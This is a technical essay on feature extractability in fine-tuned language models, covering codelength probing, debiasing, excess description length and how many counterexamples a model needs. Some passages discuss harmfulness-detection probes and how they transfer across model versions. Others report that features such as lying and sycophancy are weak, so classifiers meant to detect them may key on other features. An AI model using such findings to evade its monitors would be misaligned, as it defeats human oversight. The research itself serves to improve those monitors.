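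| BERT's weights | Compression for word overlap | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| Pre-trained | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing (eight versions) | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the codelength for word overlap to about 60% of its original value. The two-feature network predicts a decrease, since overlap is correlated with entailment in MNLI. A change this large would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had been lazy.

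The absolute compression values look too high. On balanced yes-or-no labels, a probe that is right 60% of the time cannot have a compression above about 1.24, but the table gives 1.4. If the calculation measured the uncompressed labels in bits and the probe's loss in natural logarithms, every compression would be 1.44 times too large, which would explain the figure for random weights. This constant factor would not affect comparisons between models.

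Mendelson and Belinkov also probed nine general properties of sentences, such as the tense of the main verb. Average compression fell for all nine after fine-tuning on MNLI, though by 0.04 or less for three of them. It fell from 3.05 to 2.38 for tense, and from 2.41 to 1.61 for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Their explanation is that predicting missing words, the pre-training task, depends more closely on such properties than judging entailment does.

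Before fine-tuning, compression was higher for tense than for word overlap (3.05 against 1.9), and afterwards it was lower (2.38 against 3.2). The two features had different probing datasets, so we can't be sure that tense was easier to extract at the start or harder at the end. But each dataset stayed the same throughout, and the codelength of word overlap relative to that of tense fell by more than half. Although BERT's design did not change, a researcher who used the pre-trained model's ratio for the fine-tuned model would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

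### Why debiasing made the bias easier to extract

Debiasing is meant to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. In the methods Mendelson and Belinkov tested, a weak model first learns the bias, and its predictions then change how the main model trains. One method, *debiased focal loss*, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *p* is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. With γ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 when *p* is 0.9 and by 0.81 when *p* is 0.1.

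All eight debiased versions fine-tuned on MNLI did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the misleading template pairs, and word overlap was easier to extract from all eight. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 made overlap even easier to extract. So a model can stop following a spurious feature while that feature becomes more prominent in its representation.

A possible reason is that the feature is still useful to a debiased model. Suppose the weak model gave entailment a probability of 0.9 for every MNLI training pair with full word overlap. Focal loss with γ = 2 would then reduce the total weight of the 2,158 entailment pairs to about 22, while the 261 other pairs would keep a total weight of at least 211. In the reweighted data, overlap would be evidence against entailment by about ten to one. In the two-feature network, a feature's scale grows whenever the readout uses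 it, whether the readout weight is positive or negative, so training on these data would still strengthen the overlap feature. The example assumes an unusually uniform weak model, and Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation.

The link between robustness and extractability is also weaker than the MNLI results suggest. Mendelson and Belinkov measured the correlation between the two for seven combinations of bias and dataset. Six correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26, but each was based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two debiasing methods left word overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did (compressions of 4.2 and 4.1 against 4.6) and still did better on the misleading pairs. So debiasing can improve predictions without making the bias easier to extract, and better predictions are not evidence that the bias has left the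 representation.

### Abilities under a wrapper

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability that the model still has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter occurred, and in one version 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter *a* and 0.1% for *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

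Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the model's old ability in place and put a small change on top, which they call a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, a hundredth of the average rate in pre-training, they could make the model go back to counting *a* by deleting 5 to 15 neurons, which also made it worse at counting *b*. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the output of the model's blocks about as well as before fine-tuning. The probe did noticeably worse only when the learning rate was ten times higher and pre-training had included very few examples of counting *b*.

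They also tested the result on language models trained on simple children's stories. They pre-trained the models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Two of the fine-tuned models put twists in only 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of further training on stories with twists, they reached 44% and 56%. A model pre-trained without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps. Probes could still detect twists in the fine-tuned models' internal vectors, with little loss at the lower learning rate.

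The probing results show that a linear probe with plenty of data could still read the information, but they do not include codelengths. Information can survive fine-tuning and still take more data to extract, as several of BERT's sentence properties did after training on MNLI. Relearning speed comes closer to measuring ease of extraction, with the whole network as the probe. In the counting task, a fine-tuned model that had often counted *b* in pre-training relearned to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 steps, while one that had rarely counted *b* needed about 3,000. A model that had learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Fine-tuning had preserved most of the ability in every case, but how easily the model recovered it depended on what it had learned before.

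### How much does fine-tuning write into the weights?

A long codelength can mean that a model has a lot to learn about a feature, or that the labels remain hard to predict even after it has learned all it can. Donoway and colleagues separate the two with *excess description length* (EDL). They take the codelength of the training labels, with the model predicting each batch before training on it, and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

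$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss in bits when the model trained on the earlier examples predicts example *i*, θ* denotes the final weights, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the final model's average loss on new data.

In the invented example with 1,000 sentence pairs, the entailment labels took 655 bits and the word-overlap labels took 280. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, each new entailment label takes 0.4 bits to encode and each new overlap label takes 0.05. The EDL is then 655 − 400 = 255 bits for entailment and 280 − 50 = 230 bits for overlap, so fine-tuning wrote nearly the same amount of predictive information into the weights for both features. The codelengths differ by 375 bits, and 350 of those come from the greater uncertainty that remains in the entailment labels after fine-tuning.

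If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero. The model may memorise the training set, but this does not help it predict new labels. Encoding new labels with the finished model would therefore take about as many bits as the training labels took, and EDL is the difference between the two. EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse on new data, as overfitting does. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average as long as no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data.

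Donoway and colleagues use excess description length (EDL) to distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a model already has from *teaching* it a new one. When the model already has the ability, a few examples are enough to bring it out, so the information gained per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When the model lacks the ability, the gain per example can rise at first, because the model has to see many parts of the task before it can put them together. A change of answer format can obscure this difference, because models learn formats quickly and so gain information early on that is unrelated to the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting only the bits for the answer itself.

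Their paper is mainly theoretical and only previews its experiments. In one, models that first learned a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. If the full results confirm this, earlier training can make a task easier to learn by a much larger factor than the changes in BERT's compressions.

*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) partially checks the codelength that EDL starts from. The researchers taught a model to assign sixteen possible labels to 128 items and varied how many of the labels were independent random choices. Each choice carries four bits, so the data contained a known amount of information, between 4 and 512 bits. The estimated codelengths ranked the conditions correctly but were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true amounts, so such estimates are better for ranking than for exact amounts.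 To get this result, the researchers had to let later blocks use the original frozen model whenever it gave a shorter code.

EDL does not identify which feature fine-tuning has strengthened. If features *s* and *t* both always match the label, as in the second row of the scales table, a network that relies on *s* and one that relies on *t* can make the same predictions on the training data and on new data of the same kind, and can have the same EDL. Their representations could still be very different. To find out which feature became easier to extract, a researcher has to probe the fine-tuned model.

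### Reusing a probe from the base model

Training a new probe for every version of a model takes labelled data and work, so researchers have tested whether an old probe is good enough. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a *distilled* reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

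Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, where the probes did worse to begin with, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

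This happened even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. Directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts in the distilled models. If the rotation alone determined the loss and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe on a distilled model would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but it kept 88% to 98%. A linear probe's output depends only on the part of a vector that lies along the probe's weights, so movement perpendicular to those weights does not change it.

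A probe trained on the successor always beat the transferred one, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUC. In all eight cases, it also scored higher than the base model's own probe did on the base model, which suggests that harmfulness had become slightly easier to extract. The transferred probe would have missed part of that change. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Codelength depends on the probabilities, so a transferred probe could keep its AUC and still take more bits to encode the labels.

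Tsatsos found that fine-tuning only by reinforcement learning barely changed a model. The cosine similarity between the fine-tuned models' vectors and the base model's was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about 1°, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. In other work he cites, sparse autoencoders trained on base models worked almost as well on the chat version of Mistral-7B, but poorly on the chat version of a small Gemma model. A probe is therefore likely to still work after some kinds of fine-tuning, but it has to be tested after a new kind.

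The successful transfers show that a feature can stay readable in roughly the same direction after fine-tuning, but not that its codelength stays the same, let alone its codelength relative to another feature's. Word overlap was already linearly readable in pre-trained BERT, and fine-tuning changed its ease of extraction relative to tense by a factor of two. A codelength measured on a base model describes the weights from which fine-tuning starts, so it is reasonable to use it to help predict the effects of fine-tuning. Only a new measurement can establish how easy features are to extract from the fine-tuned model.

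## Does ease of extraction predict which feature a trained model will use?

Lovering and colleagues tested whether the features' relative extractability before fine-tuning and the evidence against the spurious feature in the fine-tuning data together predict which feature the fine-tuned model will use.

### How many counterexamples does a model need?

To control that evidence, Lovering and colleagues sorted inputs into four groups.

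| Group | Intended feature | Spurious feature | Correct label | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | present | present | 1 | yes |
| Neither | absent | absent | 0 | yes |
| Spurious only | absent | present | 0 | at a rate the researchers chose |
| Intended only | present | absent | 1 | never |

If the training data contain only the first two groups, either feature predicts every label, so relying on either one fits the data equally well. Each spurious-only example is a counterexample, because a model that relies on the spurious feature gets it wrong. But if only 1% of the training examples are counterexamples, such a model still gets 99% right, so there may be little pressure on it to change. The model's error on spurious-only test examples shows how much it relies on the spurious feature.

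The researchers first tried this on their 200,000 number sequences, in which the spurious feature is the presence of the number 2 and the intended features' codelengths range from 0.29 to 398 kilobits. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to extract as the spurious one, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers match, which had a relative extractability of 0.001, the network still failed with a large share of counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues add in a footnote that every network learned to correctly label sequences with both features, but that the networks did not learn to do so for sequences with only the intended feature. A network can therefore stop making the spurious mistake without learning the intended rule.

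For the 20 pairs of grammatical and spurious features, they began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. They fine-tuned each model at counterexample rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds at each rate. They recorded the lowest rate at which the model's test F-score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) exceeded 0.99.

Models needed fewer counterexamples to use the intended feature when it was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the rate of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the intended feature's relative extractability was highest, the models used it without any counterexamples, although the spurious feature fitted the training data just as well.

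Much of this correlation comes from the spurious features. In BERT, the codelengths of the intended features range from 93 to 443 bits and those of the spurious features from 12 to 3,421. The spurious feature's codelength alone correlates at −0.71 with the rate BERT needed and −0.73 with the rate RoBERTa needed. Dividing by the intended feature's codelength adds almost nothing for RoBERTa, but for T5 it strengthens the correlation from −0.27 to −0.67. The data are therefore stronger evidence that a hard-to-extract spurious feature does little harm than that the ratio is the right way to combine the two codelengths.

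The exact correlations also depend on the choice of measures. In a summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues use the average test F-score instead of the lowest sufficient rate. A higher F-score is better, so the expected correlation is positive. They report 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and only 0.14 for the GloVe network. When they kept the lowest sufficient rate but replaced codelength with the area under the validation loss curve, T5's correlation strengthened to −0.81 and BERT's weakened to −0.64. The direction of the effect is the same for all four pre-trained transformers under every measure, but the order of BERT and T5 reverses, so these results don't establish that extractability predicts BERT's behaviour better than T5's.

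Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since some other property could cause both. For instance, a word that often begins a sentence might be easy to extract and might also affect the classifier early, for a reason unrelated to the probe's success. They suggest first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make a grammatical feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

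There is also a less interesting reason to expect a correlation. The probe for the intended feature learned to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, and counterexamples train the model to make the same distinction. The probe also has the same architecture and initial weights as the model.

### When a reward replaces the label

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning of a chat model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a score for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether extractability still predicts which feature a model uses after this kind of training. They started from a version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews and used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning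 method.

In one of their tasks, each prompt begins with a rating out of ten. GPT-2 gets a high reward for continuing a high rating with positive text and a low rating with negative text. A separate sentiment classifier scores the text. The intended feature is a high rating, and the spurious feature is the word "review" after the rating. The four groups and the counterexample rate work as before. Cruz and colleagues measured codelengths as Lovering and colleagues did, by training GPT-2 as a classifier.

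Six such tasks had relative extractabilities between 0.19 and 5.64. Without counterexamples, the average reward on prompts that contained exactly one of the features rose with relative extractability, as the hypothesis predicts. GPT-2 also needed more counterexamples to earn a high reward on spurious-only prompts when the intended feature was harder to extract. The required counterexample rate was 1% when the intended feature was the word "film" rather than "movie" (relative extractability 0.65), 5% for the rating (0.57) and 50% for a feature based on counting spaces (0.19).

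The two tasks at the ends of this range use the same two features with their roles swapped. One feature is a dash at the start of the prompt, and the other is a parity: whether the first eleven tokens (words or pieces of words) contain an even number of spaces. Cruz and colleagues chose the parity because they expected it to be practically impossible to extract. The extremes of the correlation therefore test whether GPT-2 prefers a punctuation mark to a parity, and few people would have doubted that it does.

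On intended-only prompts, GPT-2's reward rose with the counterexample rate in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it saw in training, and that these did not carry over to the fourth kind. They also point out that in the rating task, unlike in perhaps all the others, each feature corresponds to particular tokens at particular places in the prompt.

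Something similar may explain the result for counting spaces. At high counterexample rates, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. At a rate of 50%, half the prompts are spurious-only and a quarter have neither feature, so negative text is right three times out of four. Because negative text is always right on spurious-only prompts, the high reward there at 50% may come from a model that ignores both features, so it is weak evidence that the model eventually learned to count spaces.

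Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the fine-tuned model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they took this to mean that training had not converged. They argue that practitioners would discard such models too. But if training fails more often when the intended feature is hard to extract, leaving out these runs changes the relationship they were measuring, in a direction that is hard to guess. They repeated the experiment with a larger GPT-2, but used the smaller model's codelengths because they lacked the hardware to measure the larger model's.

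In an appendix, Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer on the same four intended features that Lovering and colleagues had used for sequences of numbers. The features kept the same order, from the presence of the number 1 (easiest) to a match between the first and last numbers (hardest), but their relative extractabilities ran from 1.01 down to 0.29, compared with 1.26 down to 0.001 in the earlier experiment. Cruz and colleagues used a different network and a vocabulary of ten digits instead of 50,000 numbers. Both studies found that harder features need more evidence, but the ratios from one could not have predicted the counterexample rates in the other.

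### Thirty-seven features, two at a time

Six tasks or 20 pairs is a small sample for judging whether features have a stable ranking by ease of extraction. In 2026, another group of researchers compared many more features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. They used 37 yes-or-no features of a passage, such as whether it is in Spanish, is in capitals, contains a planted word or contains a lie. The main experiment used no counterexamples. Another language model wrote most of the passages so that each combined chosen values of two features, and a third model checked them.

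In one case, the researchers trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, which can be done perfectly using either the language or the presence of code. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features give opposite answers. They could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They trained on both pairings of each (the other pairing here is English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests.

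Their two main methods for running the contests were fine-tuning the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" after reading the passage and a question about its category, and training a linear probe on the frozen model's vectors, averaged over all the tokens in the passage. For each contest they computed a margin, *m<sub>AB</sub>*, the classifier's average log-odds for the answer from feature *A* over the answer from feature *B* on the two kinds of test passage. They measured it in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1.

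The margins fitted a simple rule, in which each feature has a single number for its *strength*:

$$m_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

The researchers fitted the strengths, which work much like chess ratings, on all pairs but one and predicted the remaining pair, repeating this for every pair. The feature with the higher strength won in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's reference to being an AI were among the weakest, so a classifier trained to detect one of them may instead learn a stronger feature that coincides with it in the training data.

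These percentages show that the outcomes are consistent with each other. If leetspeak beats tone and tone beats lying in a model, leetspeak will nearly always beat lying. The percentages do not yet show that ease of extraction predicts use, because the researchers computed a feature's strength from the contests it had won and lost with the same method on the same model. To explain why one feature beats another, we need a quantity that doesn't come from the contests, and the researchers found one for linear probes.

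### Why a linear probe follows the larger difference

Let **d**<sub>*A*</sub> be the difference between the model's average vector for passages with feature *A* and its average vector for passages without it, with feature *B* equally common in both groups. Let **d**<sub>*B*</sub> be the corresponding difference for *B*. For simplicity, suppose each feature moves the average vector by a fixed amount, whether or not the other feature is present. If **m** is the overall average, the average vector is **m** + ½(**d**<sub>*A*</sub> + **d**<sub>*B*</sub>) for passages with both features and **m** − ½(**d**<sub>*A*</sub> + **d**<sub>*B*</sub>) for passages with neither.

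A linear probe trained on these two groups, with a strong enough penalty on large weights, points roughly from one average to the other, so its weights are proportional to **d**<sub>*A*</sub> + **d**<sub>*B*</sub>. A passage with *A* and without *B* has the average vector **m** + ½(**d**<sub>*A*</sub> − **d**<sub>*B*</sub>). Relative to the midpoint between the training groups, its score is

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf d_A+\mathbf d_B)\cdot(\mathbf d_A-\mathbf d_B)=\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mathbf d_A\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf d_B\rVert^2\right)$$

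The cross terms cancel, even if the two differences point in similar directions, so the score is one number for *A* minus one number for *B*. The researchers found the same form in the margins. Under these assumptions, a feature's strength is half the squared length of its difference vector, which can be computed before training a classifier. If **d**<sub>*A*</sub> has length 3 and **d**<sub>*B*</sub> has length 2, the score is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the probe gives the answer that *A* suggests. In the experiment, the lengths of the difference vectors described the probe strengths well, including those of odd features such as capitals and a planted random string.

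The formula also implies that it should not matter which way the features are paired in training. If we train the probe on passages with only *A* against passages with only *B*, and then test it on passages with both, the two factors in the product swap and the result stays the same. The pairing almost never mattered for the probes, but it sometimes mattered a great deal for fine-tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, it learned to classify by mood. When the passages were either confident and sad or hedged and happy, it learned to classify by confidence. The features and starting weights were the same in both cases, so a single strength for each feature cannot explain the reversal. The researchers could not find what determines when such reversals happen.

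### Where probes and fine-tuning disagree

Over the 37 features, the strengths from probing and from fine-tuning have a rank correlation of only 0.63, compared with 0.87 on an earlier list of 21 features. The two methods disagree most on the features added later, which include planted marks and safety-relevant behaviours. Fine-tuned models rely on planted marks more than the marks' effect on the average vector would suggest.

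Averaging over the passage is probably part of the reason. If a planted word occurs once in 150 tokens and affects only its own vector, it contributes 1/150 of the average, whereas leetspeak affects nearly every token. A fine-tuned model answers from its vector at the last token of the prompt, and attention can bring information there from a single earlier position. The researchers offer this as an intuition and say they could not determine the cause. But when they measured the difference vectors at the last token instead of averaging over the passage, using the same model and features, the correlation between the vectors' lengths and the fine-tuning strengths rose from 0.63 to 0.85.

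The two methods also responded differently to changes in the input. In one test, the prompt named a feature and asked the model to classify by it and ignore everything else. Fine-tuning on such prompts made the model rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, although it relied somewhat less on a few of the strongest features when they were named. The probe's results hardly changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and so could have influenced every vector the probe averaged. A prompt can apparently change which feature a fine-tuned model uses without much changing how the model represents the passage.

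In another test, the researchers made the losing feature more intense. To strengthen lying, for example, they replaced passages containing a false claim with passages in which every sentence was absurdly false. This moved the probe towards the losing feature by an average of 0.22 nats and reversed one of 663 contests. It moved the fine-tuned models by an average of 3.7 nats. Among the fine-tuning contests, 58% of those that had been nearly tied changed winner, but those with margins of 10 to 30 nats did not. One fine-tuned classifier still confidently grouped a passage of pure falsehoods with the truthful ones, because that passage and the truthful training examples were both unemotional.

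Ease of extraction is also a limited predictor when two features are almost equally easy to extract. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on such features produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. These outcomes depend on the random seed, so no measurement of the starting model alone could predict them.

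An automated system ran most of the experiments. The researchers checked its reports and some of its headline numbers but did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, only some of which they read. Passages meant to differ in two features could easily differ in others, and the classifier might be using those. They checked a few obvious candidates. Length predicted the winner 53% of the time and topic 50%, both close to chance, but a predictor that used only word counts was right about 67% of the time. They attribute this to features such as language and code, which come with different vocabularies.

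The contests also used classifiers, whereas developers mostly train models to generate text. Using the earlier list of 21 features, the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance to answer cheerfully after one kind and gloomily after the other. When one feature in a pair was clearly stronger than the other, the behaviour always depended on the feature that the classifier had used. This agrees with what Cruz and colleagues found in their own generation tasks.

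### The amount of training data

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) introduced the notion of availability that Paren borrows. It finds that a model can use a more available feature even when a less available one predicts the label better, and that common vision models rely on more available features more than the statistics of the data justify. Predicting which feature a model will use therefore requires comparing ease and reliability on a common scale. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures both in bits, and in its account the preferred feature depends on the number of training examples.

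They treat learning as choosing the shortest description of the training labels. Using a model *p* to describe *N* labels costs

$$J(p,N)=L(p)+N\,\ell(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *ℓ*(*p*) is the average number of bits each label still takes once the model is known. A simple feature has a small *L*, and a reliable feature has a small *ℓ*. With few examples the first term dominates, so the simple feature wins. With many examples the second term dominates. If the intended feature is more complex and more reliable, the learner switches to it at

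$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{spurious}}}{\ell_{\text{spurious}}-\ell_{\text{intended}}}$$

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and a rule based on shape takes 1,000 (both figures are invented). Shape always gives the right label, but colour does so only 75% of the time, so a learner using colour needs another 0.81 bits to encode each label. The learner should switch from colour to shape at about 1,170 examples, when those extra bits add up to the 950-bit difference between the rules. If colour is right 90% of the time, the learner needs only 0.47 extra bits per label, and the switch should come at about 2,030 examples.

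Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers to classify whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, each digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many.

In another version, more training data made networks stop using shape, the intended feature. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Half of the images followed one colour rule and the other half followed the opposite rule, so colour alone did not predict the label. But the last column of pixels held one of 50 patterns that went with the first rule or one of 50 that went with the second. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which rule applied and read the label from the colour with certainty.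 This rule is complicated, and networks used shape until they had enough data to make learning the patterns worthwhile. They then switched to the colour rule, which would fail on images without the patterns. Limited training data can therefore keep a model from using a complicated spurious feature.

To estimate *L*, Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature except one, so that a network could learn only from that one. For each such network, they measured something close to Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels while the network is still learning. They then varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns the network would have to memorise, and compared the predicted switching points with those of trained networks. The correlation was 0.976.

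This is the closest match between prediction and outcome in any of these experiments, and it comes from the easiest setting. The features were separable by design, the networks were small and started from random weights, and the measuring network had the same architecture and training procedure as the network whose behaviour it predicted. Even here, the theory predicts a sudden switch from one feature to another, whereas the networks changed gradually and relied on both features around the switching point. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training lowers *L* for features the model has already learned to represent, but their experiments do not include pre-trained models.

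The formula also helps explain why the number of counterexamples mattered in the 37-feature study, for both probes and fine-tuning, while their share of the training data did not. Take a set with 1,000 examples that have both features, any number that have neither, and 20 counterexamples. A learner that uses only the spurious feature can predict the labels perfectly when that feature is absent. When it is present, the learner has to record which 20 of the 1,020 examples are exceptions, which takes about 142 bits. With 100,000 examples that have both features and the same 20 counterexamples, this takes about 275 bits. With 2,000 counterexamples, which restores the original share, it takes about 14,200 bits. The pressure to learn the intended feature therefore less than doubles when only the examples with both features increase a hundredfold, but increases a hundredfold when the counterexamples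 do too.

Lovering and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed within each experiment, so the rate and number of counterexamples rise together and the correlations are the same with either measure. The choice of measure matters when comparing experiments, because a rate of 0.1% means 200 counterexamples in their sequences of numbers and two in their English sentences.

### Choosing a probe that resembles the training

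A measure of ease predicts the result of training best when its probe resembles that training. The clearest evidence comes from the 37-feature study, where the model and features stay the same. The size of a feature's effect on the averaged vectors predicts the results of a probe on those vectors well, but predicts fine-tuning results only moderately well. Measuring the effect at the token from which the fine-tuned model answers closes much of the gap. The strong correlations that Lovering and colleagues found also fit, since their probe was the model itself, learning from the same kind of sentences. So does the close match that Marty and colleagues report. We cannot rank the correlations across the studies because one correlates extractability with a counterexample rate, another two rankings of features, and the last two dataset sizes.

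Cruz and colleagues' results suggest that the measurement need not closely resemble the training when one feature is much easier to extract than the other. They measured codelength by training a classifier, and the ordering it gave broadly predicted what GPT-2 would write after reinforcement learning. The method of measurement matters more when the two features are similarly easy to extract. Fine-tuning sometimes leads the model to use the other feature when the way the two coincide is reversed, and a probe on averaged vectors doesn't predict this change.

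The more closely a probe resembles the training run, the more compute it takes. At the extreme, the probe is the training run itself, which predicts the result perfectly but doesn't explain it and saves no compute. Measuring codelength already takes many training runs, which is why Marty and colleagues kept to small networks. Researchers can save compute by measuring each feature instead of each pair, since 37 features need 37 measurements but form 666 pairs. This assumes that a feature has the same codelength whichever feature it competes with. In BERT, however, the codelength for subject-verb agreement ranges from 93 to 192 bits across the seven pairs that involve it, because the sentences and the accompanying spurious feature change.

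A researcher can make the measurement match training where that is easy. A probe at the token where the model will answer approximates full fine-tuning better than one averaged over the passage. If the training prompts will name the intended feature, the measurement has to include that instruction and let the network's weights change, because in Qwen the instruction had almost no effect on what a probe could read from the frozen model.

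## Why is it hard to compare ease of extraction across model sizes?

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for entailment on a small model and a large model from the same family, and the codelength is shorter for the large one. The large model may have learned to represent entailment better, but its vectors also have more entries, so its probe has more weights, and the researcher has more layers to choose from. These differences can change the codelength even if neither model has learned anything about entailment.

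### The same probe is stronger on a wider model

A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature has one weight for each entry of the vector, plus an intercept. The smallest GPT-2 has a *hidden width* (the number of entries in its vectors) of 768, so the probe has 769 adjustable numbers. Models with about 8 billion weights commonly have a hidden width of 4,096, which gives the probe 4,097.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 shows what the extra weights allow. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to label *n* examples yes or no, and the theorem counts how many of them a linear classifier can fit without a mistake. The points must be in *general position*, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) gives the count for classifiers without an intercept, and *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear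 classification problem* (2023) gives it for classifiers with one. For a probe with an intercept on vectors of width *d*, the count is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The share of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> labellings that the probe can fit equals the probability that *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most *d* heads. For four points in a plane, three tosses give at most two heads with probability 7/8, so a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the four values of (*a*, *b*), the two it can't fit are XOR and its reverse.

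With 2,000 examples, the 1,999 tosses give about 1,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 22. The share therefore rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of widths.

| Hidden width | Share of the labellings of 2,000 examples that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 768 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |
| 950 | 1.4% |
| 1,024 | 87% |
| 1,050 | 99% |
| 4,096 | 100% |

At width 4,096, a probe can reach 100% accuracy on its 2,000 training examples whatever the labels are, so that accuracy is no evidence about the feature. At width 768, perfect accuracy on the same number of examples would be strong evidence of a real pattern. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that a probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labelings when there are twice as many examples as dimensions. Counting the intercept as a dimension, that threshold is 1,538 examples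 for the narrow model and 8,194 for the wide one.

However, real vectors are rarely in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to data that lie in a small part of the space. They prove that a linear classifier can fit at most as many labellings as Cover's formula gives for the number of dimensions the examples span. If the vectors of a 4,096-wide model spanned only 500 dimensions, a probe could fit almost none of the possible labellings of 2,000 examples.

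A trained model's vectors usually vary at least a little in every direction but a lot in only some of them. A probe needs very large weights to use the directions with little variation, and a penalty on large weights prevents this. The probe's capacity therefore lies somewhere between the number of directions with a lot of variation and the full width of the vectors, and a researcher has to measure it, for example with control labels.

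### Width without learning

A wide model can also make a feature linearly readable without having learned anything about it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables, each between −1 and 1, through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. They trained a linear probe to recover the variables from the network's output. When the network was untrained, with random weights, the probe's R² rose smoothly with the network's width and reached almost 1 at a width of about 100.

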